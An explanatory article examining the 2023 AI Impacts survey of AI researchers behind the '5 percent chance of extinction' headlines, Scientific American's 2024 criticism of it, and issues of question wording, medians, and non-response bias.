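# Scientific American's 2024 criticism of the survey behind the "5 percent chance of extinction" headlines

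## What did the survey find, and what did Scientific American object to?

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) is a questionnaire about the future of artificial intelligence. In 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, sent it to people who publish research in the field. The 2023 results reached the news in the first days of January 2024, mostly as a single number. Semafor published "Researchers think there's a 5% chance AI could wipe out humanity" on 4 January. New Scientist's report, which OODA Loop and other outlets quoted, was headlined "There's a 5% chance of AI causing humans to go extinct, say scientists". On 26 January, Scientific American published an article by the journalist Chris Stokel-Walker in which critics objected to the survey's questions, sample, funding and purpose.

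In the result behind the headlines, at least half of the researchers who answered put the chance of AI causing human extinction, or a similarly permanent disaster for the species, at 5 percent or more.

### The survey and its respondents

Katja Grace, a co-founder of AI Impacts (Pillay, 2024), has led all four rounds of the survey. It had 352 respondents in 2016 and 738 in 2022. For 2023 the team collected the names of everyone who had published in 2022 at any of six leading venues, up from two in the previous round. These were five conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and the Journal of Machine Learning Research. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the survey ran from 11 to 24 October 2023. In that time 2,778 people answered at least one question, about 15 percent of those the invitation emails reached.

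*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported the results as a preprint, a paper posted before journal review. Much of it concerns timing, and its central concept is high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The respondents' combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance that HLMI would be feasible by 2047, thirteen years earlier than the 2022 forecast. A very similar question, about when machines could take over every occupation, produced a date of 2116, and the surveyors could not explain the gap.

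Among AI's effects on society, respondents worried most about the spread of false information, which 86 percent thought deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years. About 68 percent considered good outcomes from HLMI more likely than bad ones, though nearly half of these optimists still gave at least a 5 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome. Among the pessimists, 59 percent gave at least a 5 percent chance to an extremely good outcome. Seventy percent wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority.

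Nearly all respondents got a question about the long-run effects of HLMI, assuming it will exist at some point, and divided 100 percent among five outcomes ranging from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Nearly all also got one of three more direct questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", which includes futures where people survive but permanently lose control over what happens to them. The median answer was 5 percent for the "extremely bad" outcome and for two of the direct questions. It was 10 percent for the third, which asked about humans failing to control advanced AI.

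The 5 percent figure was not new in January 2024. AI Impacts had already reported a median of 5 percent for an extremely bad long-run outcome in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, and had noted that the figure was the same in 2016. The number in the headlines had not changed in seven years, even though forecasts of when HLMI would arrive had moved a long way in fourteen months. At least one outlet, VentureBeat, led with the timelines, in *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*.

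### What a median of 5 percent means

To find a median, put all the answers in order and take the middle one. Half the respondents, or slightly more, gave that number or a higher one. Suppose eleven researchers give these probabilities of extinction or similar, in percent:

0, 0, 1, 1, 2, **5**, 10, 10, 20, 50, 80

The sixth answer is the middle one, so the median is 5 percent. Six of the eleven said 5 percent or more, but only one said exactly 5. The mean, which is the sum of the answers divided by eleven, is about 16 percent. If the person who said 80 had said 10, the median would stay at 5 and the mean would drop to about 10. If everybody below the middle had said 0, the median would still be 5.

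Writing that "researchers think there is a 5 percent chance" suggests that they share this estimate, but ten of the eleven gave a different one. It is clearer to write that "the median answer was 5 percent", since that describes only the middle of a scattered set of answers.

The real answers were scattered too. On the main extinction-or-similar question, which 1,321 people answered, Grace and colleagues found a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent, much as in the invented group. The published percentages for the question about the five outcomes, which 2,704 people answered, allow a rough breakdown. About 42 percent of respondents gave "extremely bad" outcomes less than a 5 percent chance, about 38 percent gave them 10 percent or more, and only about a fifth gave them from 5 to just under 10 percent. One respondent in ten gave them 25 percent or more.

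Headlines varied in which qualifiers they kept. Those in Semafor and New Scientist dropped both "at least" and "or similar", as did Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction*. Gizmodo's opening sentence also attached the 5 percent to AI becoming uncontrollable, although the one question about loss of control had a median of 10 percent. FOX 9's *AI brings at least a 5% chance of human extinction* (2024) kept "at least", and Washington Examiner's *AI 'superintelligence' would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim* used "or greater", but neither included "or similar". AI Impacts had kept both qualifiers in its own launch summary, writing that median respondents put "5% or more" on "human extinction or similar".

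The two omissions have opposite effects. Leaving out "at least" probably makes the finding seem milder than it was, because readers cannot tell how many respondents went well above 5 percent. Leaving out "or similar" makes it harsher, since the chance of extinction alone cannot be larger than the chance of extinction or something like it. Grace concedes this second point in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a long defence of the survey's methods that she wrote later. She says it is unclear how much probability respondents placed on literal extinction, that some evidence suggests the share is low, and that shortening the result to "risk of extinction" can mislead.

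Even careful headlines such as "AI brings at least a 5% chance" made 5% sound like the minimum risk, although a large minority of respondents put the risk lower.

Some outlets also got the statistics wrong. The Independent's *There's a 5% chance of AI causing humans to go extinct* reported that 48 percent of participants saw a 5 percent chance of extinction or another extremely bad outcome. In the paper, 48 percent is the figure for optimists only, and the figure for all participants is 57.8 percent. IFLScience's *Many artificial intelligence researchers think there's a chance AI could destroy humanity* called the 5 percent a mean, but the true mean is three times as high.

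Grace told New Scientist that a general belief in a "non-minuscule risk" was more telling than the exact percentage. In the same report, Émile Torres of Case Western Reserve University said that surveys of this kind "don't have a good track record" of forecasting AI.

### The objections in Scientific American

In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Stokel-Walker opened with the headlines but criticized the survey itself. He correctly reported the median, writing that half of respondents gave a 5 percent or higher chance of extinction "or similar". He quoted four critics, three of whom work in AI and had been invited to take the survey.

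Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He liked some of them but objected that many are written from the viewpoint of people who already fear an AI catastrophe, and that some require respondents to assume HLMI will one day exist, which not every researcher accepts.

Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, filled in the survey and later regretted it. He objects that the survey encourages speculation about extinction without specifying a mechanism, and that this speculation draws attention away from more urgent harms AI is causing now.

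Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, did not reply to her invitation to take the survey, because she generally ignores emails from strangers asking her to do more work. She objects that the six venues leave out the leading AI ethics conferences, and she suspects that people who get less email, or who strongly want to share their views, are more likely to respond.

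The fourth critic, Nirit Weiss-Blatt, is a communications researcher and journalist, and there is no indication in the article that she was invited to take the survey. She has studied effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do the most good with given resources. Some of its funders support work on extinction risk from AI. She said that more and more people are reconsidering whether EA should set the agenda for the AI industry and its regulation. Her quoted remarks do not mention the survey. Stokel-Walker connected EA to the survey by reporting that Open Philanthropy and Effective Altruism Funds, which both back EA causes, had given money to AI Impacts, and that unnamed researchers thought this might have influenced the questions.

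Grace is the only surveyor Stokel-Walker quotes. She argued that at least one survey should find out whether AI researchers regard existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe) as a real concern. She and her colleagues also pointed out that they had responded to earlier complaints about small numbers by inviting more people from more venues. On the tie to EA, she said she had written up the counterarguments to the idea that AI will drive humanity extinct.

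The headline, "AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks", goes further than the article, which supports only the weaker claim in the line beneath it, that the survey "may have been biased toward an alarmist perspective". Showing exaggeration would require a figure to compare with the 5 percent, such as the answer similar researchers give to a more neutrally worded question, or the estimate of those who ignored the invitation. Stokel-Walker gives no such comparison, and none of the four critics estimates how much the faults they describe raised the median. The objections may still be right, but the article only gives reasons to suspect a bias, without establishing its size or even its existence.

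The criticism also leaves unclear what the survey supposedly exaggerated. If the charge is that AI researchers are less worried than the results suggest, then Mitchell's point about who answers and Dietterich's about loaded questions are relevant, and data could settle both. If the charge is that the actual risk of extinction is below 5 percent, the relevant point is another of Dietterich's objections, that most respondents don't do a careful risk analysis when they give a number. That objection would stand even if every AI researcher had answered a perfectly neutral question. Van Erven's worry about distraction doesn't depend on whether the figure is accurate.

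### Publication, the FAQ and the 2024 round

The 2023 results had not been peer reviewed when Scientific American ran its criticism. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published the peer-reviewed version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* in October 2025 in the Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research, where the 2016 survey had appeared in 2018. The new version covers the 2022 and 2023 rounds together and reports the same main forecasts. Its abstract gives much more prominence to bias than the preprint's did, and its third sentence reports that most groups responded at similar rates. Peer review gives some assurance that the methods are sound by the standards of the field, but not that the respondents are right about the future. Grace and colleagues had already warned in the preprint against treating the respondents' predictions as "a reliable guide to objective truth".

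Grace wrote her FAQ at about the same time, since she describes the 2023 paper in it as just published. She doesn't name Scientific American, but she addresses most of the article's themes, including who responds, whether funders have an influence, and whether guesses about the far future are worth collecting. She says criticisms of the method mostly come from "basic misunderstandings", but acknowledges that experts' predictions shift with the framing of the question and that bias from people who do not respond is hard to eliminate.

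Scientific American later cited research of this kind itself. Its article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* refers near the start to "real-world surveys" in which AI researchers see human extinction as a plausible outcome.

Grace wrote the FAQ to prevent confusion about the 2024 survey, whose results she described as "coming soon". AI Impacts has since published them as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The subtitle, "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", suggests that forecast dates have moved earlier again. The group's announcement calls it the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, which is hard to reconcile with the 2,778 who answered in 2023. The announcement gives no new median for extinction or a similar outcome.

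## Did the wording of the questions push the answers up?

Two of the critics in Scientific American thought the questions were part of the problem. Thomas Dietterich disliked their "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective" and thought almost any result could support an alarming conclusion once respondents had to assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would exist. Tim van Erven complained that the questions included no mechanism for extinction and were vague about the AI's capabilities and timing.

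Satisfying both critics at once is hard. Assuming HLMI gives respondents a defined level of capability to think about, while dropping the assumption leaves them free to doubt HLMI but gives them a less specific idea of the AI in question. The surveyors tried both approaches, so readers can partly check each complaint.

### The four wordings

Nearly every respondent answered the general question about the long-run effects of HLMI and one of the three direct questions about "extinction or similar". The surveyors assigned the direct question at random and put it at the end of the questionnaire. Grace and colleagues published the medians and means in their preprint and added the exact share for each direct question in the journal version.

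| What respondents put a probability on | Respondents | Median | Mean | Answered 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General question: an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, assuming HLMI exists | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| Main extinction question: "future AI advances" causing extinction or similar | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Loss-of-control question: "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causing extinction or similar | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
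| 100-year question: "future AI advances" causing extinction or similar "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

If assuming HLMI inflated the answers, the general question, which makes that assumption, should have the highest numbers in the table. A researcher might think there is a 50 percent chance that anyone ever builds HLMI, and a 10 percent chance that HLMI, once built, leads to extinction. She should answer 10 percent when asked to assume HLMI, but about 5 percent when asked about "future AI advances", or a little more if she thinks weaker AI could also cause extinction. But the direct questions, none of which mentions HLMI, all have equal or higher medians and higher means than the general question.

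Dietterich was right that many researchers don't take such machines for granted. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports that 51 percent of respondents agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI, a looser term for AI of roughly human ability) is inevitable, while 24 percent disagreed and 25 percent chose neither. So a fair number of people who took the 2023 survey probably doubted the premise of the general question. But there is no sign that accepting it for the sake of argument raised their estimates.

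This check is fairly weak, because the questions differ in other ways too. The general question came earlier and gives human extinction as its example of an extremely bad outcome. By the time respondents reached a direct question, they had already imagined a world with HLMI and estimated the probability of something like extinction, and some may have carried both into their answers.

The answer format also differs. Someone who would answer 50 percent to a direct question has to take those points from four other outcomes in the general one, which probably holds down the highest answers. That would explain why the general question and the main extinction question have the same median but very different means. A commenter on *AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, raised another possibility, that some people may think severe disempowerment would be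 good. Such people could, without contradicting themselves, give a high probability to disempowerment and a low one to an "extremely bad" outcome. The surveyors would have needed to ask a version of the general question without the HLMI assumption to isolate its effect, and they report no such version.

The answers also changed between 2022 and 2023, though the wording stayed the same. The share of respondents giving an extremely bad outcome at least a 10 percent chance fell from 48 to 38 percent, and the mean fell from 14 to 9 percent, although the median didn't move. That change is nearly as large as the whole spread between the four wordings in 2023. Grace and colleagues also cite a 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, in which 524 machine-learning researchers considered the same five outcomes. Their median for the extremely bad one was only 2 percent, so the general question, whatever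 its faults, doesn't automatically produce 5 percent.

### The "doomer" perspective

Dietterich's complaint about perspective is harder to test, but parts of the questionnaire support it. In one block, respondents read a summary of the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that a highly advanced AI would carry out requests literally, even when the result is not what people wanted. They then answered questions about how important and how hard the problem is. In another, they read an argument for an "intelligence explosion", in which AI speeds up the research that improves AI, and judged how likely the argument was to be correct. Neither block included a counterargument. Both ideas are central to the case for existential risk, and respondents who were shown them read them before the extinction question at the end.

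Respondents did not simply accept these arguments. Most rated Russell's problem at least very important, but they didn't generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI. The median answer on the intelligence explosion was "about even chance".

Other parts of the survey are more balanced. The general question includes "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)" alongside the bad outcomes. In the AI Impacts FAQ, Grace points out that half the respondents considered everyday risks such as misinformation and inequality before the survey first mentioned extinction. But two of the eleven scenarios on that list concern powerful AI systems with the wrong goals, so not all of the risks were everyday ones. Grace doesn't report whether these respondents answered the extinction questions differently from the other half.

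The surveyors ran one clean experiment on wording, using a milder question about how much society should prioritise AI safety research. The question gave examples of such research, including work on long-term existential risks, and half the respondents saw an additional example about reducing bias in AI models. If the usual examples had made the question seem aimed at people worried about extinction, the extra example might have changed the answers. It made no detectable difference among about 1,300 people. This is weak evidence against the idea that tone drives the results, but nobody ran the same experiment on the extinction questions.

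### Naming a cause

The oddest result in the table is the 10 percent median for the loss-of-control question. Extinction caused by people's inability to control AI is one form of extinction caused by AI advances, so it cannot be more likely than extinction from AI advances in general. Yet the narrower question got a higher median, a higher mean and a larger share of answers at 10 percent or more.

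The wording probably did affect the answers. Each respondent saw only one of the direct questions, so no individual contradicted himself. But the surveyors assigned the questions at random, so the groups should have held much the same views. Their means are 3.2 points apart, and chance would typically produce a gap of about 1 point with groups of this size. The same pattern appeared in 2022, when the medians were also 5 and 10 percent and the means were 15.7 and 20.5 percent.

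The effect of the wording is smaller than the medians make it look. People favour round numbers, and a great many answers are exactly 5 or 10 percent. The median is 5 when 47 percent of respondents answer 10 or above, and 10 when 51 percent do, so a shift of about four people in a hundred was enough to double it. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* therefore overstates the effect on the extinction questions when it complains that small changes in wording "produced vastly different responses".

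At least two explanations are plausible. Naming a cause may make an event easier to imagine and so seem more likely, an error psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. Or some respondents may have misread the question and estimated how likely extinction would be if a loss of control happened.

Either way, the result counts against van Erven's objection, because the answers went up in the one place where the surveyors named something like a mechanism. Adding a 100-year limit changed little, lowering the mean by less than 2 percentage points and leaving the median at 5 percent. Van Erven might reply that "inability to control" is hardly a mechanism, and that respondents who had to work through a chain of events would give lower numbers. The survey cannot rule that out. He also has a point about what the answers mean, because two people who both write 5 percent may have quite different catastrophes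 in mind.

Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 survey that used a more concrete question. Michael and colleagues asked 327 researchers in computational linguistics whether AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war, and 36 percent agreed. This figure can't confirm or correct the 5 percent, because respondents were asked whether a catastrophe was plausible, not how probable it was. But it suggests that a sizeable minority also worries when the question specifies the scale of the disaster and the period.

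### How wording moved the dates

Wording affected respondents' forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive much more than their answers about extinction. The surveyors asked half the respondents how many years it would take for the chance of HLMI to reach 10, 50 and 90 percent, and asked the other half for the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. The first group's combined answers gave a 50 percent chance of HLMI within 17 years, and the second group's gave the same chance within 34. The same thing happened in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. The surveyors don't know which method is more accurate, so they weight the two equally to get the date of 2047.

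The survey's forecast for "full automation of labor", meaning that machines could take over every occupation, was 2116. The gap between that date and the HLMI date is even larger. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be close, but they were more than sixty years apart in all three rounds from 2016 to 2023.

Grace and colleagues suggest several possible reasons:

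- Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption.
- The question about labor followed others about particular jobs, including truck driver and surgeon, and thinking through examples may have made people more cautious.
- Some respondents may have pictured physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks".
- Others may have answered when employers would actually adopt the machines, although the instructions said to ignore that.

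These gaps make it harder to trust the extinction figures as forecasts. The surveyors say that if unimportant changes in wording move the answers a lot, even the combined answer to any one question is not an accurate guide. They also stress that the extinction result held up across four questions, and the medians were 5 or 10 percent each time. But all four asked for percentages, and three were nearly identical, whereas in the questions about dates, changing what respondents had to fill in doubled the answer.

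### Percentages and odds

In *Forecasting existential risks* (2023), Karger and colleagues changed the format much more drastically. Alongside a forecasting tournament, they surveyed college graduates with no special expertise. Some gave the chance of extinction from AI as a percentage, and their median was 5 percent. Others first read the odds of some rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their median was about 1 in 15 million, so the first group's median was about 750,000 times higher. Because the examples and the answer format changed together, we can't tell from this result which mattered more.

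In the preprint, Grace and colleagues acknowledged that a similar effect "might apply at some scale" to AI researchers, but thought expertise and mathematical training could reduce it. They added that people who had thought more about AI risk gave higher numbers, and were therefore unlikely to give radically lower ones after seeing more examples. The journal version still reports that these people gave higher numbers, but omits the prediction about how they would respond to more examples.

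Grace discusses the experiment at more length in the AI Impacts FAQ. She first argues that someone who believes the chance is 0.0001 percent, but feels obliged to write a whole number, would round to 0 or 1, and it is hard to see why they would write 5. Many respondents also wrote 10 or 50 percent, which are unlikely to be attempts to express a tiny number. She accepts that many of the 0s and 1s may stand for tiny fractions, but this would not change the median.

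This counts against the idea that respondents had a tiny number in mind and failed to write it down, but less so if they had no number in mind until the format suggested a range. The college graduates also had a median of 5 percent when they answered in percentages, so a median of 5 percent doesn't rule out the effect.

Grace also argues that if seeing comparisons with other rare events permanently lowered people's estimates, those who had thought hardest about AI risk should already have come across them and given lower answers. In the survey, their answers were similar or somewhat higher. But people often think hard about a risk because it worries them, which could hide any such effect.

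Her last and most persuasive point is that, as far as she knows, only one study has found the effect, and even if others repeat it, the lower answers may not be the more reliable ones. It isn't obvious that the known number of yearly lightning deaths is a better starting point for thinking about a new technology than a scale from 0 to 100. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the study, commented in a personal capacity under *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* that the size of the effect had surprised the team, but that it was probably smaller among the tournament's experts because most of them already had views on the subject.

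### What researchers mention unprompted

The UCL survey asked researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and left a blank space for the answer. It did not ask for any probabilities. O'Donovan's team at University College London ran it in the summer of 2024 and first reported it in *Visions, values, voices* (2025). Of the 3,718 people who wrote an answer, 3.4 percent mentioned existential risk, which the team rounds to 3 percent. The most common worry was malicious use, at 10.6 percent, followed by misuse, misinformation and jobs.

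The exact percentage depends on how the team sorted the answers. Karanam explains in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that she did most of the sorting by hand and that subjective judgment shaped the categories. She also says the 3 percent "doesn't tell the full story", because a larger group, the 4.0 percent under "alignment and control", worried about controlling advanced AI. Another 1.0 percent mentioned disempowerment, 2.0 percent advanced AI and 1.6 percent safety in general. Together, the five categories cover at most 12 percent of the researchers, since one answer could fall into several. Even on this count, about seven in eight named something else.

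O'Donovan and colleagues call their result a corrective to the focus on long-term, speculative risks. They criticise the 2023 survey, saying that its request for probabilities "sheds very little light on diversity or uncertainty" among researchers and doesn't allow for other ways of framing risk. That is a fair description of the extinction questions but not of the whole survey, which had the list of eleven concerns and a space for adding others, though only 115 people used it.

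The results of the two surveys conflict less than the headlines suggest, because the UCL team asked researchers for their biggest worry, while AI Impacts asked how likely they thought a disaster was. A researcher might think there is a 10 percent chance that AI will one day cause extinction or something similar, and be almost certain that fake videos will distort the next election. If asked for her one biggest worry, she may well say fake videos. The UCL team would then count her under misinformation, and AI Impacts would count her among the 47 percent who gave extinction or similar at least a 10 percent chance. Misinformation was also the most common serious concern in the AI Impacts survey.

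The UCL result shows that few researchers bring up extinction first when nobody mentions it. This supports the critics' view that the surveyors chose the subject, but it doesn't show that 5 percent is too high. Readers who took the January 2024 headlines as a sign that AI researchers were preoccupied with extinction were mistaken.

### Extinction or disempowerment

The surveyors added "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" to include futures that are effectively the end of humanity. That is reasonable to ask about, but it makes it hard to tell how much of each answer refers to extinction. One respondent might put 1 percent on everybody dying and 4 percent on people permanently losing control of their future, another might put the reverse, and both would answer 5 percent.

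It is also unclear what counts as disempowerment. Seventy-three percent of those who answered the question about concerns thought authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations deserved substantial or extreme concern. Some respondents might count a permanent regime of this kind as disempowerment of the human species, while others might not, because the rulers would still be human.

In the FAQ, Grace notes that some respondents wrote in risks other than extinction, and that AI researchers she hears from often seem more concerned about other things. She thinks the distinction doesn't matter for many purposes. But she concedes that "risk of extinction" can mislead, perhaps more than one would expect, because "extinction" may bring to mind different causes than the thought of losing control does.

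## Did worried researchers answer more often than others?

AI Impacts reached 18,459 researchers, and about 15,700 of them did not respond. If those people were less worried about AI than the ones who replied, the survey has non-response bias, and the 5 percent median overstates the concern of AI researchers as a whole.

Two of the critics in Scientific American didn't answer the survey. Margaret Mitchell ignored her invitation and suspected that other busy senior researchers do the same, while Thomas Dietterich declined because of the questions. Mitchell also objected that the surveyors had again left out the main AI ethics conferences.

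### Who was on the list

Mitchell named two conferences that the survey left out, FAccT (on fairness, accountability and transparency) and AIES (on AI, ethics and society). Their omission limited who was invited, which is a separate problem from non-response. It probably had little effect on the median. Suppose the two conferences had added 1,000 names to the 21,800 the surveyors collected, and these people had replied at the usual rate and all given extinction less than a 5 percent chance. The share of respondents answering 5 percent or more on the general question would have dropped from 57.8 percent to about 55 percent, and the median would have stayed at 5 percent.

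Her point is stronger as one about expertise, because people who study AI's effects on society may know more about some of the survey's topics, such as inequality and biased systems, than people who design algorithms. Grace and colleagues did find that people from the four venues added in 2023 gave similar answers to people from the original two. But the new venues also publish mostly technical work, so we can't infer from this what ethics researchers would have said.

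### How the surveyors recruited people

Grace and colleagues found email addresses for 20,066 of the people on their list and announced the survey to them in early October 2023. To test the effect of payment, they then offered $50 to one twentieth of the list and nothing to another twentieth. The paid group replied at a substantially higher rate, so they offered everyone $50 or an equivalent reward, such as a donation to charity, for a questionnaire that they estimated took a typical person 16 minutes. Most people received their invitation on 15 October and four reminders before the survey closed on 24 October. Because 1,607 emails bounced or failed, the 15 percent response rate is calculated from the remaining 18,459.

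The payment gave people with no interest in the subject a reason to take part. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", though it named some of the surveyors and their institutions and linked to earlier rounds of the survey.

In the AI Impacts FAQ, Grace argues that these clues made little difference. The summary of the 2016 survey covered only timelines, and the page on the 2022 survey mentions extinction only some way down. She also sent the 2022 invitations with different combinations of logos, some including that of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley group that warns of extinction from AI. All the combinations got similar response rates, though she says this was not a careful experiment.

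However, Grace and colleagues concede in their paper that recipients were increasingly likely to recognise the survey because earlier rounds had drawn so much attention. Dietterich evidently recognised it, since he complained that the questions were slanted "as in previous years". The vague invitation probably hid the topic from most recipients, but not from those who had followed the debate, who are the most likely to have strong views on either side.

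The survey's 15 percent response rate is below the 26 percent median in an analysis of 199 surveys cited by Grace and colleagues, but above the roughly 10 percent expected for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. Grace also notes that the University College London survey, which found that few researchers mention extinction unprompted, had a 4 percent response rate. Non-response is therefore at least as strong a reason to doubt that finding as to doubt the 5 percent median.

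But a normal response rate can still produce a biased result. Some medical journals expect surveys to have a response rate of at least 60 percent, because the error depends on the share of people who don't answer and how much their views differ from those of people who do. If the two groups are 10 points apart, a survey with a 60 percent response rate is off by 4 points, and one with a 15 percent response rate is off by 8.5.

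### The complaint that few people answered

The complaint about small numbers in earlier rounds is related to the idea that only a handful of people answered the extinction questions. Grace thinks this idea comes from a misunderstanding of how the survey worked.

To keep the questionnaire short, the surveyors gave each person only some of the questions, including just one of three versions of the direct question about extinction. The 100-year version has only 655 answers from a survey of 2,778 people mainly because most respondents were given one of the other two versions. In total, 2,637 respondents, or 95 percent, answered the version they were given.

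The surveyors assigned the question versions at random, so a smaller group only makes the result less precise. With 1,321 people, chance would rarely shift a percentage by more than about 3 points. In 2022 the two direct questions had only 149 and 162 answers, for a margin of about 8 points, so the complaint about group size had more substance then. The medians were the same in the much larger 2023 groups.

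### Dropping out and never starting

Very few respondents quit when they reached the extinction questions, so dropouts who found the questions silly could not have left only the worried to answer. Ninety-five percent of those who answered anything finished the survey, and people answered, on average, 96 percent of the ordinary questions they saw. Grace calculates in the FAQ that the median would still be 5 percent even if everyone who dropped out or skipped a direct question was among the least worried. Only 73 percent finished the 2022 survey, so dropouts could have skewed its results more.

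Dietterich's refusal would not appear in these figures because he never started the survey. Another 492 people opened it but left without answering any questions. Grace considers any bias from this group small, because they could see only the first three pages without answering a question, and only the third of those mentions extinction.

The 492 people who closed the survey could matter more than she suggests. If all of them would have given an extremely bad outcome less than a 5 percent chance, the share giving 5 percent or more would fall from 57.8 to about 49 percent, and the median would fall below 5 percent. But that is very unlikely, since people also close surveys because they are busy. If just 30 of them would have answered 5 percent or more, the median would stay at 5 percent.

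A far larger group, about 15,200 people, never opened the survey. Nobody knows what they think, so the surveyors could only compare their backgrounds with those of the people who answered.

### Which researchers replied less often

Grace and colleagues looked up public information about 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents, all chosen at random. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69 percent as likely to respond as the average person contacted, so about 10 percent of them replied instead of 15 percent. People in Asia were 84 percent as likely to respond as the average person contacted. Industry researchers were 61 percent as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66 percent as common.

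Mitchell was right that senior people tend not to reply, and as a woman working in industry she belongs to two other groups that were also less likely to reply. The claim in the paper's abstract that most groups responded at similar rates is therefore generous. The surveyors compared five characteristics and report sizeable gaps for four, but they give no figure for the fifth, the year people started their PhD.

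These gaps affect the median only if the missing groups would have given different answers. On seniority, the paper has figures for the general question:

| Respondents | Share giving an "extremely bad" outcome at least 5% |
|---|---|
| All | 57.8% |
| 100 or more citations | 62.3% |
| 1,000 or more citations | 59.0% |
| 10,000 or more citations | 56.3% |
| Started PhD by 2003 | 54.7% |
| 5 or more years in current field | 54.4% |
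| 10 or more years in current field | 51.4% |
| 20 or more years in current field | 48.0% |

Highly cited authors answered much like everybody else, so inviting them more persistently would probably have changed little. Time in the field made more of a difference. Of researchers with 20 years or more, 48 percent put the chance of extinction at 5 percent or higher, so their median was just below 5 percent. Grace and colleagues' conclusion that seniority had "little effect" is fair for citations but less so for experience. Still, if every researcher in the field had answered like the most experienced ones, the headline figure would have been only slightly lower.

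The other response gaps matter less, or probably lowered the estimates. Academics and industry researchers both had a median of 5 percent on the direct extinction questions. Women generally expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but only about one in ten of the people in the comparison were women. Respondents who studied in Asia as undergraduates had a median of 10 percent, compared with 5 percent for those from Europe and North America, so more replies from Asia would probably have raised the estimates.

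This evidence is only partly reassuring. Two professors of the same age, with the same job and number of citations, can disagree completely about extinction. If only the worried one replies, a comparison of this kind won't reveal the bias.

### People who had thought about the subject

The surveyors also measured interest more directly, by asking how much thought people had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Those who answered "a lot" or "a great deal" had a median of 9 percent on the direct extinction questions, compared with 5 percent for those who answered "a little" or "very little."

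Respondents who had barely thought about the subject gave the same median as everybody else. Grace considers this strong evidence that worried people didn't produce the headline figure, because someone who has barely thought about a subject is unlikely to fill in a survey out of passion for it.

A rough calculation supports her. Only 10.3 percent of respondents said they had given the matter "a great deal" of thought, an answer the survey illustrated with "This has been a particular interest of mine". This group should include nearly everyone who works on preventing an AI catastrophe. Even if everyone in this group gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 percent chance, and all of them were removed from the results, about 53 percent of the remaining respondents would still have given 5 percent or more, so the median would not change.

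The answers from respondents who had thought "very little" about the risk deal with the suspicion that campaigners flooded the survey. They help less if sceptics stayed away. A researcher who thinks talk of extinction is nonsense has probably spent little time on it, and if she ignores the invitation for that reason, she is missing from the "very little" group too. Those who remain in the group may be people who hadn't thought much about the risk but found it plausible when asked.

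### How different would the others have to be?

We can work out how much disagreement among non-respondents it would take to change the result. Respondents make up 15 percent of the researchers contacted and non-respondents the other 85 percent. For the share who would answer 5 percent or more on the general question, this gives:

share of all researchers = 0.15 × 57.8% + 0.85 × share of non-respondents

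The median for respondents and non-respondents together is at least 5 percent if at least half of them would give an answer of 5 percent or more. For that to be true, at least about 48.6 percent of non-respondents would have to give such an answer.

| If this share of non-respondents would say 5% or more | Then this share of all researchers contacted would |
|---|---|
| 57.8% (same as respondents) | 57.8% |
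| 48.6% | 50% |
| 40% | 43% |
| 25% | 30% |
| 10% | 17% |
| 0% | 9% |

The median would fall below 5 percent if the share of researchers who would say 5 percent or more were a little over 9 points lower among those who didn't reply than among those who did. That would happen if researchers who would say 5 percent or more were about 1.4 times as likely to reply as the rest. Academics were more than one and a half times as likely to reply as people in industry, so a difference of that size is quite possible. But it would have to come from people's views about AI, and the invitation gave most of them little reason to base their decision to reply on those views.

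Refusals like Dietterich's could also be enough to lower the median. If 16 percent of non-respondents stayed away because of their views and would all have answered below 5 percent, while the others would have answered like the respondents, the median would be on the edge of falling below 5 percent. In 2024 AI Impacts added a link where people could explain why they didn't want to take part. Only twelve did, and two of them mentioned, among other motives, wanting to prevent consequences they expected from such research. One objected to advocacy for slowing AI, the other to long-term risks getting attention at the expense of "systemic problems". Grace takes this to suggest that something like 10 percent of non-respondents might have such reasons, though she doubts it is that many. At 10 percent the median would stay at 5 percent. But two in twelve is 17 percent, and twelve volunteers are far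 too few to tell whether the true share is closer to 10 or 17 percent.

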